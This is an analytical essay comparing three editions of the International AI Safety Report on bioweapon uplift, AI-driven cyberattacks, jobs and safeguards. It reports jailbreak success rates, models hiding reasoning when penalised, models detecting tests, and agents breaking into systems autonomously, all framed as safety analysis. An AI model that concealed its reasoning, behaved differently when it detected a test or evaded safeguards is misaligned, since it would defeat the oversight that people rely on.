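The 2024 judgment was about a lack of evidence that AI is dangerous, while the 2026 judgment was about a lack of evidence that it is safe. Both can be true of the same model at the same time, so the change between them is not a step along a single scale, unlike the IPCC's move from "likely" to "very likely".

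Suppose, for example, that 100 people attempt a harmless task that resembles one step of the real work. Half of them have only the internet, and 5 succeed. The other half also have an AI model, and 10 succeed. The success rate is 10 percentage points higher with AI, and the standard error of that difference is

√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −4 to +24 points. Because it includes zero, someone looking for proof of danger would report no strong evidence that the model helps, but someone looking for proof of safety could not rule out a 24-point increase, which would more than triple the success rate. With the same success rates and 200 people in each group, the interval would run from about 3 to 17 points, which would show that the model helps and rule out the largest effects.

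The two standards suit different decisions. Scientists assessing a risk normally wait for evidence before they assert that something is dangerous. A company about to release a model has to consider what happens if it is wrong. If a safeguard costs $10 million and an attack would cost $100 billion, the safeguard is worth having if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 1 in 10,000. A company can therefore take the precaution even if it thinks an attack is very unlikely, so readers can infer little about the probability of an attack from three companies having done so.

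The reports also differ in whose judgment they present. The 2024 report gave its own finding of "no strong evidence", while the 2026 report described what companies had been unable to rule out. The 2026 report's own view was that "substantial uncertainty remains" about how much AI increases the overall risk.

Two phrases appear in more than one edition and allow a better comparison. One is "rule out". In 2024 Bengio wrote that future large-scale threats were "hard to rule out". In 2025 he wrote that it was becoming "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". By 2026 the doubt was about models that companies were already releasing. The 2026 passage also differs in that it is about help for novices, not large-scale harm as such. Still, the shift from future models to released ones is probably the most important change in the three chapters.

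The other phrase is "mixed", which Bengio used for the evidence on uplift in 2024 and Bengio and colleagues used again in 2026, although the evidence had changed. Earlier studies had found no effect or a small one, generally not statistically significant. In 2025 Anthropic published a study in which models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did on stand-ins for tasks involved in acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic was testing its own model, but a company has little reason to exaggerate how dangerous its product is, unless it values a reputation for caution.

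The 2026 report gave three reasons to discount the earlier studies: the participants may have been unrepresentative, the samples were small, and the models had since improved. The first two could also apply to the new study. The chapter doesn't give the number of participants in any of the uplift studies, so readers can't work out which effects each one could have detected. An industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, had helped pay for another study with novices, but that study had not reported results when the report was finished.

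### Materials and skilled hands

Some experts think that better plans matter little. A novice would still need equipment and regulated materials, and would have to carry out complex procedures. Much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and can't easily get it from a text. Bengio noted in 2025 that even some state weapons programmes failed because of problems with production and delivery.

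The strength of this argument depends on which step AI makes easier. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of producing a sound plan and a 1% chance of managing the physical work, for an overall chance of 0.5%. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan to 95%, the overall chance is still below 1%. If it raises the chance of managing the physical work to 10%, the overall chance is 5%, ten times what it was. The sceptics' case therefore depends mainly on the claim that AI can't help much with physical laboratory work.

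In 2024 nobody had evidence on whether AI could supply the tacit knowledge needed for laboratory work. Experts agreed that models able to interpret pictures and video would be better at troubleshooting this work in real time, but no one had tested it. By 2026 models could help in this way, and one study had found that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI can supply some tacit knowledge. The result weakens the sceptics' argument but doesn't refute it, because the study measured the quality of the model's advice, not what a novice could do with it.

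Better studies are hard to run. Testing real weapons work could break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, so researchers use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of the relevant information. The lack of evidence affects sceptics as well as their opponents. Sceptics can list the material barriers, but they can't show how well those barriers would stop a determined person with a capable model. The 2026 summary calls the strength of these barriers "difficult to assess".

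The barriers also matter less to someone who already has training and a laboratory. Experts still disagree about whether AI would mostly make such people more efficient or mostly create new dangers from beginners. OpenAI's "medium" rating was about trained people and the 2025 precautions were largely about beginners, so the table above doesn't show the same risk growing. Trained people are also better able to use specialised AI tools for biology, which the big companies' safeguards don't cover. One survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

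The next edition could make its judgment easier to follow by separately rating what models know, how well they plan, and how much they help people with physical work. The evidence in the 2026 report is strong on models' knowledge, fairly strong on their planning, and thin on their help with physical work.

### From exploring to using

Evidence about hacking has been much easier to collect than evidence about biological weapons. Researchers can legally let a model attack a simulated network, and companies that sell AI can watch how customers misuse it. The three editions are also easier to compare on hacking.

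| Edition | What AI could do | Whether attackers used it | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Basic challenges and narrow tasks | They "might" | No substantial evidence that AI could tip the balance towards attackers |
| 2025 | Low- and medium-complexity tasks | State-sponsored groups were "actively exploring" it | "Unclear" |
| 2026 | Find flaws and write malicious code, but not run a whole attack alone | Criminal and state-linked groups were "actively using" it | "Uncertain" |

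In 2024, according to Bengio, AI systems could break into a highly insecure website on their own but could not carry out attacks that required planning over many steps. By the 2025 report, they could solve easy and medium challenges in "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into systems built for the purpose. But in one set of tests, no model working without guidance solved a challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. State-sponsored hackers were using AI for routine tasks such as translating technical papers and fixing errors in scripts.

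The 2026 report cites a much more serious case. An AI company reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI "strong".

The change from "exploring" to "using" is one of the clearest cases in the series of a judgment becoming firmer. Both words describe whether attackers use AI, and the change is based on real incidents as well as laboratory tests. Part of it may reflect better reporting, because AI companies disclosed misuse more often in 2025 than before. But a single well-documented case is enough to show that attackers use AI, so the increase in disclosure matters more for estimates of how much they use it.

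The 2026 chapter also assesses whether AI has made cyberattacks more frequent or more damaging, and this is the series' nearest equivalent to the IPCC's attribution statement. For several kinds of attack, the chapter gives the trend between 2024 and 2025 and assesses how far AI contributed. It says AI "very likely" contributed to the rise in deepfakes and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), but that AI's contribution to the theft of data and login details "appears to be limited".

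The International AI Safety Report bases these judgments on whether AI can do the task and whether several sources report attackers using it for that purpose. This evidence is weaker than the IPCC's fingerprint studies, which could distinguish one cause of warming from another. A rise in recorded attacks could come from AI, better detection or something else.

### What the 77% measured

The best-known number in the 2026 chapter comes from a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Bengio and colleagues write in the executive summary that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software", but according to the chapter, the contest organisers had planted those vulnerabilities. They needed a known total to calculate a percentage, and nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a real program contains. The agent also found some flaws that the organisers hadn't planted.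 These aren't included in the 77%, but they are better evidence that the agent would be useful outside a contest.

According to the chapter's key findings, the result put the agent in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. But in the fuller account later in the chapter, the finalists all used AI systems, so the ranking may come from a different contest.

The editions also cite scores from different tests, so someone comparing them could conclude that AI had got slightly worse. A chart in the 2025 report shows OpenAI's o1 scoring 79% at detecting vulnerabilities in a test connected with the same DARPA challenge, up from 21% for GPT-4o. Bengio left that score out of the summary, where he described AI as capable of low- and medium-complexity tasks. A year later, the summary's main evidence on hacking was a similar score from a different test. Repeating one test in both editions would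 have shown readers how much had changed.

### Twelve runs out of twelve

One key finding of the 2026 chapter was that AI systems "cannot yet execute" cyberattacks autonomously, a judgment that is now out of date. At the time, systems lost track of what they were doing in long attacks and could not recover from simple errors without help.

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

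The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. The abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the design had passed through a security review and the aim was to see whether models could find their own way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

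GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate were 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be 0.78¹² ≈ 5%, so the true rate under these conditions is probably above 78%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was trying to stop them, and an error in the setup gave them a head start. Switching off the safeguards makes the test less representative of the public version, which refuses most requests of this kind. It matters less for judging capability, because someone could steal a model, find a way around its safeguards, or wait for an open-weight model to catch up. The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation, because a real security team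 might notice an intruder within five hours, and the test can't measure how often that would happen.

Other tests support the result but suggest that the models still have limits. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 difficult challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

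Some of the evidence also came from real systems. The 2026 chapter mentions that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete real-world attack, but in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any person directing them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of the cases last summer in which models reached real systems during tests, they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. That is less impressive than what the Astra models did, but many real networks have exposed passwords.

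### Attackers or defenders?

The reports changed little on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In 2025 Bengio wrote that AI's effect on the balance between them "remains unclear", and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that it "remains uncertain" which side will benefit more. Evidence about AI's abilities does little to settle this, because both sides can use the same abilities. A thief can use a model to find a flaw in software, but the software's owner can use the same model to find the flaw and fix it.

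In 2025 Bengio said attackers would probably gain if AI automated tasks needed for attack but not the matching defences, or if attackers got access to advanced AI that some defenders lacked. He thought hospitals and small firms were especially exposed, because they have little money for security and often run old software. Even a defender who knows about a flaw may need weeks to test and install a patch, and attackers don't have to worry about disrupting a hospital.

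Defenders also need to be much more thorough. If a network has 20 flaws that an attacker could use, and its owner fixes each in time with a probability of 95%, the chance that at least one stays open is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

At 99% the chance falls to about 18%. An attacker needs only one opening, but the same arithmetic means that a modest improvement in defence can prevent many attacks. This is the main reason to think AI could eventually favour defenders. Defenders can also check new code before they release it.

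David Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow in the near term. His argument resembles Bengio's second condition, but the obstacle is less access to the technology than the difficulty of using it safely on a working network. The 2026 report similarly states that defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check their quality.

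The 2026 data can support either side. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform both attack and defence within months, and software makers then issued patches at record rates, as Martin reports.

Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said early in November that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries. This suggests that attackers were exploiting a smaller share of the flaws found, perhaps because owners were installing patches in time or because attackers had not caught up yet.

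The surge in discovered flaws is hard to interpret by itself, because flaws that people find are often fixed. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. Software could therefore become safer in a year when people discover far more flaws, provided that users install the patches before attackers exploit the flaws.

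*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (National Cyber Security Centre, 2026), from the agency's annual review, called it "highly likely" that AI would increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers. Then, on 24 November, the agency announced that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were using cheap open models and software made for testing security, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. This is evidence that attackers are using AI more, and probably that they are doing more harm, but the agency was counting attacks that involved AI, and some of those might have happened without it.

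The Astra results came out a week later. The agency responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and urged organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The advice is sensible, but the test network had no defenders, so the results don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. To find out, the institute would have to test attackers against defenders who also have a model.

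The word "uncertain" is still right for the long run, but it is probably too cautious for the next year or so, because attackers can use new models immediately and many defenders can't. The next edition could judge each period separately and track how often attackers exploit a flaw before the affected system's owner has installed the patch. That rate would fall if AI were helping defenders more than attackers, regardless of how many flaws people find.

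## Effects on jobs

Researchers learned much more about AI and employment between 2024 and 2026, but the views reported in the series diverged. The summaries of the first two reports described what "many economists" expected, while the third states that "economists disagree". On cyberattacks, by contrast, new evidence made several of the reports' judgments firmer.

| Edition | Executive summary | Chapter |
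|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "Many economists" expect that new jobs and higher demand could offset job losses, "possibly completely" | Some economists think AI could destroy jobs faster than new ones appear, but a dramatic fall in demand for labour is a "relatively fringe" scenario |
| 2025 | "Many economists" expect the same, "partly or potentially even completely" | Some think widespread automation and lower wages are possible within ten years, while others expect no sudden change soon |
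| 2026 | Some expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others argue that automation could significantly reduce employment and wages | Similar views, but the second applies if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks |

Bengio had already written "partly or completely" in the 2024 chapter, so the word "partly" in 2025 is less of a retreat than it looks. The original sentence was also weak, since an economist can expect that new jobs *could* offset the losses while thinking this is only one possibility. In 2025 the sentence stayed in the summary but was dropped from the chapter.

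In the chapter, Bengio and colleagues attribute the gloomier view to economists considering AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, a condition the 2026 summary leaves out. Someone could hold this view and still expect new jobs to make up for those lost to more limited AI, so the two groups may be closer than the summary suggests.

### Who gets the new work?

The optimistic argument starts with lower costs. Suppose a translation agency employs 100 people, and AI lets each of them translate twice as much. If customers want no more translations than before, the agency needs only 50 people. But cheaper translations attract more customers. If demand rises by half, the agency needs 75 people, and if demand doubles, it needs all 100 again.

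Customers who save money on translations can also spend it on other things, which creates work in other industries. Some of that work is in new occupations. More than 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940, according to a study that Bengio cited in 2024.

The pessimists can accept all of this and still doubt that the new work will go to people. Earlier machines mostly took over physical or routine tasks, so displaced workers could move to jobs that required judgment or language. AI that can do most cognitive tasks might also do the jobs they move to. The outcome then depends on how much of the new work still needs a person:

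change in jobs = (new work × share done by people) − jobs automated

Suppose AI replaces 100 jobs in a year, while growth and new products create enough work for 120. If people do 90% of the new work, they gain 108 jobs, for a net gain of 8. If they do half of it, they gain 60 jobs, for a net loss of 40. If they do 10% of it, they gain 12 jobs, for a net loss of 88. People need to do about 83% of the new work (100 ÷ 120) to avoid a net loss.

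AI could also lower wages. If it can do an hour of someone's work for $5, few employers will pay a person much more than that for the same result. Some demand for people would probably remain, because customers may prefer a human or want one in charge.

Slow adoption would help workers in either case by giving them time to retrain. Companies have often taken decades to reorganise around a new technology, but pessimists argue that AI agents could spread faster because they can take over whole sequences of tasks.

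Even if there were as many new jobs as lost ones, not everyone who lost a job would be protected. Studies that Bengio cited in 2025 found that displaced workers earned 5–30% less after finding new jobs, for up to 20 years. A government that did nothing because new jobs might completely offset the losses could therefore leave many people much worse off.

### The evidence in the 2026 report

The share of American workers who used AI at work rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. In most experiments in real workplaces, AI raised productivity on particular tasks by 15–30%. As the translation example shows, such gains can raise or lower employment.

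Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no relationship between AI and overall employment. The researchers compared changes in employment with AI adoption or with "exposure", a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or help with.

Other studies found effects on particular groups. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelancers who could program machine-learning systems rose by 24%, which is some evidence that AI also creates work. In the United States, employment in occupations exposed to AI fell for younger workers but held steady or rose for older ones. British firms with high exposure slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions.

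The 2026 summary treats two of these findings as one when it reports weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, "such as writing". The chapter's evidence on writing comes from the freelance platform, and the chapter doesn't give the freelancers' ages or experience. The findings on young workers come from separate studies.

### Young workers fall further behind

The best-known of those studies, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), now has another year of data. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The study follows the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total, each month from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

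Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap between more and less exposed occupations.

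The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where AI mainly complements workers.

By the study's new method, the gap has grown by four percentage points, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The first version of the study, which the 2026 report cites, put the decline at 13%, but that estimate adjusted for events that affected a whole firm. Comparing it with the new figure would overstate the growth as six points.

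It is harder to tell whether AI caused the gap. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms. However, it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* also reports that estimates adjusted for firms' overall hiring now depend more on how the researchers set up the analysis.

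Danish data also cast doubt on AI as the main cause. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes research that found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were the main cause, the decline should be larger at firms that use it. However, firms that adopt AI may differ from others in other ways, which makes this comparison less reliable. *In AI-exposed jobs, only the youngest workers are losing ground* (Olson, 2026) also mentions a New York Fed study of job postings, which found that demand for exposed roles began to fall before ChatGPT was released. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

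Both optimists and pessimists can accept these findings without changing their minds about the larger argument. Optimists expect some groups to lose work while total employment holds steady. Most pessimists worry about AI that can do nearly everything, which they don't claim exists yet. If optimists gave steady overall employment a 95% chance at this stage and pessimists gave it 90%, observing it would multiply the odds in the optimists' favour by only about 1.06 (0.95 ÷ 0.90).

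### The economists' letter

On 13 July 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and two other researchers released an open letter on AI and the economy. More than 200 people had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days, the number of signatories was approaching 2,000.

The four-sentence letter warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It lists large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. It says economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to understand the change and steer AI so that it complements people.

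Economists who put the chance of mass job losses at 5% or at 80% could all sign this statement. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the broad support to the text being "tight and vague". The signatories also include technologists and former officials, so their number is a poor measure of opinion among economists.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT signed, although he has estimated that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. He wants to redirect AI development because he thinks it is currently aimed at displacing people from meaningful work. Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, fears that societies will have only a few years to adapt. Both agree that governments should prepare, but they expect quite different effects.

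John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He pointed out that nobody had steered the steam engine, and blamed those who steered nuclear power for destroying it. This is a good objection to broad controls on AI, but a weaker one to collecting better data or helping people who lose their jobs.

Bengio also signed, and Newsday quotes him as calling it "highly plausible" that AI will drastically transform economies. Both are worth bearing in mind when reading the next edition, as is his speech to the Security Council.

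### Was the division new?

Most of this disagreement already existed in 2024. In that year's chapter, "some economists" thought new work would probably make up for the losses, while "other economists" thought AI could greatly reduce the value of labour. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues cited a 2020 book by Daniel Susskind and two papers that Korinek co-wrote, from 2022 and 2024, for the claim that AI could sharply reduce wages and employment. The new lead writers seem to have moved an old disagreement from the chapter into the summary.

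Economists' opinions may have shifted as well, but the clearest signs came after the 2026 report. In April the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) said that economists had often treated warnings about AI's threat to jobs with "skepticism bordering on dismissiveness". An article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026) explains that most economists still saw little evidence of disruption but were starting to take the possibility seriously, though this does not mean they expected it.

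A later *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists shows how both summaries could be accurate. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites the survey, which was published about a month before the letter. Eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net gains. Eleven therefore expected no net loss, which fits the "many economists" of the 2024 summary, and the split in forecasts fits the other summary's "economists disagree".

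The larger survey by Karger and colleagues, which ended in February 2026, asked economists to forecast the share of adults who work or are looking for work, then about 62%. The median forecast for 2050 was 58.3%, or 55% if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The researchers attribute roughly half of the drop from 62% to 55%, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

The median forecast is very uncertain. Assuming rapid AI progress, the economists' combined forecasts for 2050 ranged from about 45% to 65%, even without the most extreme tenth at each end. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. The 2025 and 2026 chapters attribute the disagreement more to different expectations about AI itself. If the survey is right, economists could still disagree about jobs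 even after AI becomes far more capable.

The 2026 summary describes the range of opinion better than the earlier ones, but it doesn't indicate how many economists expect a dramatic fall in demand for labour. The 2024 chapter made clear that few did at the time by calling the view "relatively fringe". Nobody seems to have put the question from Karger and colleagues' survey to a comparable group in 2024, so it is hard to tell whether that minority has grown. Karger and colleagues could track any change from now on by repeating their survey.

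## Whether safeguards work

The International AI Safety Reports mostly describe economists' views when they discuss jobs, but they give their own judgments on safeguards. Any future agreement that advanced AI is safe would have to depend on these judgments, because few experts would call a system safe without evidence that its safeguards work.

| Publication | Summary or foreword | Chapter or conclusion |
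|---|---|---|
| 2024 report | No known method gives "strong assurances or guarantees" against harm | Methods are "insufficient to prove that systems are safe" |
| 2025 report | Techniques are "nascent, but progress is possible" | No method can reliably prevent "even overtly unsafe actions" |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | "Tangible progress", but "significant gaps remain" | Overall effectiveness "remains uncertain" |
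| 2026 report | Safeguards are "improving" but show "significant limitations" | Developers "cannot fully prevent" even overtly harmful actions |

### The main safeguards

Developers start with safety training. After a model has learned from a huge amount of text, people rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Almost all leading developers now also attack their own models and train them to resist the attacks that worked. But they can train a model only against attacks they know about, and raters sometimes reward answers that merely look good. Safety training also tends to suppress dangerous knowledge without removing it. Some developers therefore remove hazardous material from the training data, though finding all of it in such large datasets is hard.

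Filters are separate programs that check what a user asks and what the model answers, and block anything that looks dangerous. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues call them very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse. They need extra computing power, and some attacks get past them.

Besides checking single messages, a company can monitor how an account behaves over time, what an AI agent does, and what reasoning a model writes down before it answers. It can then close the account or stop the agent. But if developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to hide that reasoning without changing its behaviour.

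Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model. Researchers have found patterns in these computations that correspond to particular people, places and errors in computer code. In principle, interpretability could show why a model behaves well, which observing its behavior cannot. In 2024 Bengio wrote that the most ambitious interpretability methods were not yet useful for practical applications. Two years later developers still made little use of interpretability in their products, although Anthropic had begun to look inside its models for signs that they understood their situation.

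### Why passing tests is not a guarantee

Developers mostly judge safeguards by testing them. Bengio described these tests in 2024 as "spot checks", which are good for finding weaknesses but can't provide a quantitative guarantee.

Suppose testers send a model 10,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 0.03%, the chance of such a perfect score would be

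0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%, but they can't say how far below. At least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems when the 2026 report came out. If one in a hundred made one dangerous request a week, a failure rate of 0.03% would produce about 2,100 dangerous answers a week. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million requests without a failure.

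Even that would cover only requests like those in the test. Attackers look for requests that work rather than choosing at random, and there are far too many possible inputs for testers to try them all. Bengio noted in the 2025 report that some companies had given outside evaluators only a few days with a new model. The evidence on loss of control also showed that some models can detect a test.

Other industries can avoid this problem. Some nuclear regulators require operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Engineers can calculate that chance from mathematical models of the plant, without waiting for accidents. Nobody can do the same for a large AI model, because even its developers understand little about how it works.

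Some researchers want to build AI systems that come with a proof of safety. This would take a precise description of the unacceptable outcomes, a model of the world that predicts the result of each action, and a program that checks every action before the system takes it. Bengio wrote in 2025 that no practical technique yet offered "even approximate guarantees". According to the 2026 report, such proofs still don't scale to large models.

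### Three layers

Because every safeguard has weaknesses, developers combine several, a strategy known as defence in depth. The strategy is prominent in the 2026 summary, but it appeared earlier in the series. In 2024, Bengio called it practical because no single method offered even a partial guarantee.

Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

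0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Out of 10,000 attacks, 10 succeed. But if all three safeguards miss the same attacks, 1,000 succeed, and the company might as well have had only one.

Even a small overlap makes a big difference. Suppose 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three safeguards share, and the safeguards fail independently on the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 9.1% of the remaining attacks. The share that gets through is then

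0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.011

That is about 107 attacks out of 10,000, more than ten times as many as with complete independence.

In practice, safeguards probably share weaknesses, especially if developers trained them on similar examples. Attackers also look for shared weaknesses, so these matter more than the share of possible attacks that exploit them suggests. The second Key Update cites research showing that attacks designed to break each layer can defeat several layers together. The 0.1% figure is therefore a best case.

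Safeguards of very different kinds are less likely to fail together. The 2026 report compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, and notes that some layers can be outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials for a biological attack. A supplier's check on a customer works equally well whether the customer got the instructions from an AI system or elsewhere. Closing suspicious accounts adds to what filters do by limiting how often one person can try to get past them.

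Some harms require more reliable safeguards than others. A company that stops 90% of attempts to use its model for scams has done a lot of good. But if ten people each try once to get help with a weapon, safeguards that miss 10% of attempts give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 1%.

Most of these layers disappear when a developer releases an open-weight model, because users can run it without the company's filters or monitoring. The 2026 report estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Strong layers around a closed model may therefore give society less than a year before similar abilities are available without them.

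### Half the time in ten tries

In both 2024 and 2025, Bengio wrote that attackers could get round safeguards with "low to moderate effort". In the second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts succeeded about half the time, and that the success rate had been "falling slightly" for newer models. In the 2026 summary, they wrote that attacks had become more difficult.

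The apparent steady improvement is hard to confirm because the earlier judgments are about effort and the later ones are mainly about success rates. Nobody defined "low to moderate effort", and ten attempts might well qualify. The 2026 report also draws on the same published results as the Key Update, so it doesn't add independent evidence of a decline.

The results themselves are limited. They come from AI developers, who tested models shortly after release, and they cover only prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. The success rate also depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of working, a 50% success rate within ten attempts means

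1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 6.7%

A developer could truthfully report that its model resists 93% of attempts even though an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate is rough because real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures, and some models may resist a whole family of attacks.

Other findings in the reports are less encouraging than the falling success rate. One project collected over 60,000 successful attacks from volunteers and other outsiders, though that count depends as much on how many people tried as on how weak the models were. Some evidence also suggests that getting round safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. In their list of evidence gaps for 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress on "worst-case robustness", or how well models hold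 up against the best attacks, had been slow. "Improving" therefore fairly describes how models handle ordinary attacks, but overstates their progress against the best ones.

On the other hand, developers may not need to anticipate every attack if they can respond quickly. In one study that Bengio cited in 2025, a system blocked more than 95% of attacks after seeing one example of the same kind. This works only if someone notices the first attack. Bengio also wrote that it was unclear how often people used such attacks to cause harm outside research, so the laboratory results may overstate the practical problem.

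### Twelve companies with a plan

The reports also count Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, documents in which companies describe how they will test their most capable models and what they will do if the models turn out to be dangerous. Most frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously.

The 2026 summary says that 12 companies "published or updated" frameworks in 2025, so not all 12 frameworks were necessarily new. According to the second Key Update, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. If the total was exactly 12, at least seven were new. The 12 companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

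Part of this growth came from companies keeping a promise made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen developers committed to publishing frameworks.

The count also gives equal weight to very different promises. At its highest risk level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development until it has adequate safeguards. Nvidia's requires a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee, which can be the company's own ethics committee. Unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically don't set a numerical limit on risk.

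A framework can only reduce risk if the company follows it, and outsiders have little way to check because there are no standard external audits. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies kept them unevenly, doing best on measures such as marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. The OECD looked at 20 organisations that report on how they manage AI risks and found that few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world results.

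The best evidence that frameworks matter is that three companies took precautions against biological weapons in 2025, as they had said they would, even though doing so was burdensome. This shows that a framework can change a company's behaviour, but not that the added safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

### Was the finding of 2024 softened?

The writers softened the finding in the summaries and repeated it in the chapters. Nobody withdrew it.

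In the 2025 summary, Bengio wrote that the best available approaches often had "highly significant limitations" and lacked the quantitative guarantees available in other safety-critical fields. In the 2026 summary, the phrase is "significant limitations", and the word "guarantee" doesn't appear. A minister who read only the 2026 summary would learn that safeguards were imperfect and improving, but not that nobody could say how likely they were to fail.

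The chapters changed much less. Bengio wrote in 2025 that no method could "reliably prevent" even overtly unsafe actions, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that developers "cannot fully prevent" them. The second wording is slightly milder, since a safeguard could be reliable without being perfect. But they also wrote in the 2026 section that safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts", so the judgment is nearly the same.

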